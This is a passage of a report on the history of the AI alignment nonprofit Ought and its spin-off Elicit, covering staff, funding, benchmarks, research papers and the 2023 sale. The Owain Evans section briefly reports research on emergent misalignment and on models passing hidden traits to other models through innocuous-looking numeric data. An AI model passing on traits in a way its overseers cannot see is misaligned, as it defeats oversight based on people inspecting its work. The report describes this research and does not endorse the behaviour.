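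### Owain Evans

Evans did research with Stuhlmüller before joining him at Ought. Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists two grants they shared from the Future of Life Institute: $227,000 from 2015 for work on inferring human values, and $225,000 from 2018 for factored cognition. He became a research scientist at Ought in 2019, while keeping his post at Oxford.

He now directs Truthful AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, and is affiliated with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. He says on his website that he still serves on Ought's board. His recent research is on language models rather than groups of people. He and his colleagues found that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful advice on other subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. They also found that one model can pass traits to another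 through training data made up only of numbers. A person reading those numbers would be unlikely to notice, which is a problem for any safety method that relies on people inspecting small pieces of work.

### Paul Christiano

Christiano was a researcher at OpenAI during Ought's experiments and never joined Ought's research staff, but he supplied ideas and a great deal of money. By February 2020, Ought had announced $3.8 million in new donations:

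- $2,593,333 from Open Philanthropy
- $900,000 from Christiano
- $150,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype
- $100,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- $40,559 from smaller donors

About 92% of this came from Christiano and Open Philanthropy, so Ought still depended heavily on the backers it had in 2018. Christiano explained on LessWrong why he gave, calling Ought "one of the most promising projects working on AI alignment".

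Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He was still on Ought's board in December 2021, when Filan interviewed him for the AXRP podcast. He later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. His job there, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, was to design and run tests of leading models for abilities that matter to national security. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he became a senior technical adviser.

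Christiano has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation says he will also sit on its Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety practices across OpenAI, including its for-profit company. He will therefore help oversee the company that Saunders left, but from a committee inside OpenAI rather than the independent body that Saunders asked the Senate to create.

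## The Elicit team and the move to a company in 2023

### The forecasting tool

After the experiments with human judges ended, Ought turned to forecasting. It first built Ergo, a Python library for combining people's judgments with statistical models. The prediction site Metaculus ran a tournament to help El Paso County, Texas, plan its Covid-19 response, and also rewarded tools that could make forecasting easier to scale. Ought took first place for Ergo, according to *2020: Forecasting in Review*, then worked with Metaculus and developed Elicit. Ben Rachbach, who had worked on the human experiments, was technical product manager for the forecasting work. According to his entry in the business directory The Org, he led a team that won a Covid-19 forecasting competition, presumably this one.

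The first version of Elicit turned a person's beliefs into a probability distribution. A user forecasting SpaceX's value in 2030, for example, would enter a probability for each of several ranges. The ranges could overlap, and the probabilities did not have to add up to 100%. Elicit fitted a curve to these numbers, plotted it, and listed other beliefs that the curve implied. If one looked wrong, the user could change the numbers. Elicit also kept every version of a forecast along with the user's notes, so that once the answer was known, the user could see whether they had missed a factor or given one too much weight. According to *Introducing Elicit*, Ought's post for Metaculus users, the tool could also mix in the community's forecast and submit the result to the site.

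Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020) gives the reasons for building a forecasting tool. Many decisions depend on a pair of forecasts. For example, a company deciding whether to spend $10 million on ads needs to forecast its revenue with and without them. Forecasting also suited Ought's research. A model can't easily learn long-range forecasting by trial and error, because the results arrive too late, and copying human forecasters probably won't make it much better than they are. Ought thought going further would probably require something like factored cognition, and it called forecasting a "proving ground" for safely handing over thinking to machines.

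The 2020 tool tested little of this, because users still did most of the thinking and Ought had not yet added the features that would use a language model to suggest how to break down a question.

### Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland

Amanda Ngo joined Ought as a business operations analyst soon after finishing degrees in economics and international studies at the University of Pennsylvania. She had been an intern at Upstart, Jungwon Byun's previous employer. She soon took on work well beyond operations. In *Delegate a forecast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ought offered to forecast any numerical question from readers. Ngo and Eli Lifland did most of the forecasting. The team wanted to know whether people would delegate their predictions, and whether a distribution could tell them more than a written reply. Ngo also taught students to forecast with Elicit in a 2020 talk. In November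 2020, Ought launched a database of yes-or-no predictions and a tournament in which every question resolved within a week, which gave forecasters quick feedback.

She stayed on after Elicit became a research assistant. According to her speaker biography in Foresight Institute's *Innovating With AI for Wellbeing*, she built Elicit from its inception to more than 100,000 monthly users and led a team of five engineers and designers. Elicit had about 10,000 monthly users in August 2022 and over 200,000 in September 2023, so she was probably still there at some point between those dates. By 2024 she was a fellow at the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies. She says in Foresight Institute's *Amanda Ngo* that she is now trying to make AI improve people's wellbeing.

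Lifland came to Ought as a software engineering intern from the University of Virginia, where he had studied how well language-processing systems hold up against inputs designed to fool them. He has since made a career of forecasting, which Ought dropped. He is a research lead at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes scenarios and forecasts of AI progress, and a lead author of its AI Futures Model. He also co-authored the scenario AI 2027, according to MATS's *Eli Lifland*. The AI Futures Project says he co-founded and advises Sage, which builds the AI Village, and that he ranks second on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard.

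### The RAFT benchmark

At Ought, Lifland also helped lead a test of whether language models could replace human research assistants on simple sorting jobs. He wrote the resulting paper with Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought intern Neel Alex and others from outside Ought. Ought did not report where Alex went next.

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) collected 11 tasks that somebody actually wanted done. One was to decide which papers belonged in a review of research on charitable giving, and another was to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. For each task, a model got written instructions and 50 labeled examples. The team chose 50 because Elicit's users had generally been willing to label about that many. It scored the answers by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. It averaged the scores across categories so that a model could not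 do well by always choosing the most common one.

Crowd workers given the same examples and instructions averaged 0.735, and GPT-3 averaged 0.627. The biggest gap was on the bank questions, where the workers scored 0.607 and GPT-3 scored 0.299. That task had more categories than examples, so GPT-3 was given no examples of some categories. GPT-3 beat the workers on three tasks, including spotting sentences in which a court overrules an earlier decision and identifying research on AI safety. Those two tasks need specialist knowledge that most crowd workers lack, so the workers' average was a fairly low standard for human performance.

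Alex and colleagues still expected that passing the crowd workers' score of 73.5% would take substantial advances in models. About eight months later, in May 2022, *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) reported a score of 75.8%. Its method uses the examples to train a small set of added weights, whereas the GPT-3 test had put examples in the prompt. Alex and colleagues had correctly suggested that training on the examples might do better, but progress was faster than they expected.

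### The staff of 2022 and *Iterated Decomposition*

In August 2022, Ought had ten people, who worked in the Bay Area, New York, Texas, Spain and the UK. Ought did not name them all in that month's question thread, but one introduced himself as "Charlie the current ML intern", almost certainly Charlie George. Ought was hiring for five kinds of job, from machine learning to operations, and said it was badly short of people to run its servers. Maggie Appleton announced in *Joining Ought* that she would start at the end of August as Ought's first product designer.

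The best guide to who did what is a paper that came out the following January. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe a way to improve programs that call a language model many times:

1. Split the task into a few simple steps.
2. Run the program on papers for which a person has already written the right answers.
3. Find the wrong answers and trace each one to the step that caused it.
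4. Fix that step, for instance by splitting it further or rewriting its instructions, and run the program again.

The team built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE) to trace errors. It is free software that records every call to the model and lets developers look through them. The team tried the method on questions that Elicit's users ask about medical trials, then on questions about language-processing papers. Elicit's existing method picked the single most relevant paragraph and had a model answer from it.

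| Task | Elicit's existing method | Best new method |
|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups were in each experiment? | 55% | 86% |
| How well did each group stick to the treatment? | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% |

Most of the existing method's errors came from picking the wrong paragraph. One of the team's fixes was to give the model a paragraph and a question, then score the reply "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt" by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to each token. A low score meant the paragraph probably contained the answer. On the question about sticking to the treatment, this raised the share of relevant paragraphs found from 9% to 76%, partly because the new method could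 choose several paragraphs instead of only one.

These are large gains for Elicit, but they are weaker support for factored cognition. For the placebo question, the team had written the program to copy their own reasoning by listing the groups in the trial, checking whether one of them got a placebo, and asking whether the participants could tell. But nearly all of the improvement came from asking the same question about every paragraph and combining the answers. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" got 94%, although it was very poor at describing the placebo. On the language-processing papers, better selection of paragraphs raised accuracy from 38% to 55%, and showing the model examples of good answers, which involves no further splitting of the task, raised it to 69%.

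Reppert and colleagues acknowledged that their decompositions mostly helped the model cope with long texts. Models that can read a whole paper well need that help less. The developers always had the right answers to check against, so the study could not show whether people can supervise a model on questions they can't answer themselves. The team also repeated Ought's warning about competition, expecting training on results to "eventually crush" this approach unless somebody built better tools.

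### The sale of Elicit

Eight months after that paper, Ought announced that it had sold Elicit's intellectual property to a new public benefit corporation and transferred most of its staff there. Ought continued as a nonprofit and received a share of the new company.

A US charity may not sell its assets to insiders for less than they are worth, and Stuhlmüller and Byun were running Ought and were about to run the company buying its assets. Ought said that an independent board had made the decision, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation of the intellectual property. The board members were Owain Evans, Paul Christiano and the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt, and Ought said none of them had a conflict of interest in the new company. Stuhlmüller had been a director around 2020 but was not on this board.

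This was a sensible way to do it, but the directors were independent only in that they had no stake in the buyer. Evans had written papers and shared grants with Stuhlmüller for years, and Christiano had been one of Ought's main donors. Ought's announcement didn't include the price, the valuation or the size of Ought's stake, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the charity got a good deal.

The board gave two main reasons for the sale. A company could raise more money and grow faster, which the directors thought was the best way to pursue Ought's mission of using machine learning to help people find good answers to hard questions. They also thought the stake alone made the sale financially prudent for Ought. They added that it may be important to keep this kind of AI as advanced as possible.

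The financial argument for becoming a company was strong. Elicit raised $9 million in its seed round, nearly three times the total of Open Philanthropy's three grants to Ought. Fifty Years, a fund that invests in young science and technology companies, led the round. The individual investors included Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and Thomas Ebeling, a former chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Elicit's number of monthly users had also grown about twentyfold in 13 months, and each one cost money to serve.

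In the August 2022 question thread, a member of Ought's staff had given a reason to stay a nonprofit. They said that having a product helped the research because the team could learn from it which tasks to study. In the human experiments, it had often been unclear whether the method or the task had caused a failure. But building the product and doing the research could also conflict. The most useful feature for customers might not teach anyone anything about AI safety, and sometimes the best way to improve the product would just be to use a bigger model. The staff member thought the combination was working, but suspected that Ought would "have a harder time making good choices here" as a for-profit.

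The board did not address this in its announcement, except to say that Elicit would share Ought's mission. That mission is broad enough that Elicit could fulfill it by selling a good research tool, even if no one there studied whether decomposition makes AI safer. The staff member's worry seems to have been reasonable. The eight latest releases on Elicit's homepage in October 2026 were all about the product or its performance, although a homepage is an advertisement and the company may do research that isn't shown there. In the spring, for example, it had a resident researcher, Edoardo Pona, who was also doing a PhD on safety guarantees for AI agents.

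Ought has gone quiet since the sale, as its directors expected. They predicted minimal operations "for the next few years" and said Ought might resume activities if Elicit does well and returns profits to its investors. The sale is still the newest entry in Ought's *Updates*, but the organization continued to exist afterward. Evans still called himself a director on his website when he was advertising fellowships starting in January 2026.

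### Who stayed at Elicit

The company's staff biographies leave out Ought, so it is easy to miss who came from there, and a job listed as coming before Elicit may have come before Ought. Rachbach's biography described him as a software engineer at Wonder Workshop "prior to joining Elicit", but he had joined Ought in 2018, before Elicit existed. James Brady's lists Spring, an online commerce company, as the place he joined from, while The Org's *James Brady* includes time as Ought's head of engineering.

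The table compares the people who wrote or helped with *Iterated Decomposition* with those on Elicit's *Our team* page in late November 2026. Brady and Étienne Fortier-Dubois were not authors, but Reppert and colleagues thanked them for their help.

| Person | Part in the paper | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | Ran the placebo study | Chief executive of Elicit |
| Jungwon Byun | Managed the project with Stuhlmüller | Chief operating officer of Elicit |
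| Justin Reppert | Ran the other studies with George | Head of engineering at Elicit |
| Luke Stebbing | Built features of ICE | Engineer at Elicit |
| Ben Rachbach | Chose and designed the tasks | No longer on the team page |
| Charlie George | Ran the other studies with Reppert | No longer on the team page |
| Maggie Appleton | Drew the figures | Research engineer at GitHub Next |
| James Brady | Helped manage Reppert and Stebbing | Head of government partnerships at Elicit |
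| Étienne Fortier-Dubois | Wrote most of the answer keys | Designs evaluations at Elicit |

Four of the seven authors are still at Elicit. Appleton left in June 2024, according to the career list on her website's *About* page. She spent about six months at Normally, a design studio that builds early AI prototypes for technology companies, and joined GitHub's research arm in October 2025. George was no longer listed on the team page by April 2026, and Elicit does not say where he went.

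Rachbach stayed much longer. The April 2026 version of Elicit's *Our team* page still listed him as product manager for evaluation, which made him the longest-serving employee after Stuhlmüller. By late November, the page no longer listed him or six of the other 26 people who had been on it in April, including the head of design. Elicit has not said why he left or what he is doing now. Over the same months, Reppert, who has a PhD in the philosophy of mathematics, took over engineering from Brady, who moved to government partnerships.

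### Elicit in late 2026

Stuhlmüller and Byun now run a company of 26 people. At least six of them, including the two founders, worked at Ought or on its last big paper. Six of the 26 work in sales, marketing or customer support, jobs that Ought was not advertising in August 2022.

After the seed round, Elicit raised another $22 million at a valuation of $100 million, in a round led by the venture capital firms Spark Capital and Footwork. Elicit had more than 400,000 monthly users by then, and said it would use the money to expand beyond academic research and help organizations make decisions based on evidence. In October 2026, Elicit claimed in *AI for research & decision-making* that over 5 million researchers trusted it. That number probably includes everyone who has ever signed up, so it can't be compared with the monthly figures.

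Elicit users can search 138 million academic papers and 545,000 clinical trials. Elicit's Research Agent, in use since at least June 2026, gathers evidence from papers, public data and a customer's own documents, and writes it up as reports, tables or slides. A feature called Routines, added in September, updates that work as new studies appear. Elicit focuses mainly on the life sciences, but also markets the software to government bodies and makers of consumer goods, among others. Elicit wrote BioDecisionBench, a test of how well AI systems make drug development decisions, and reports that Research Agent has the best score.
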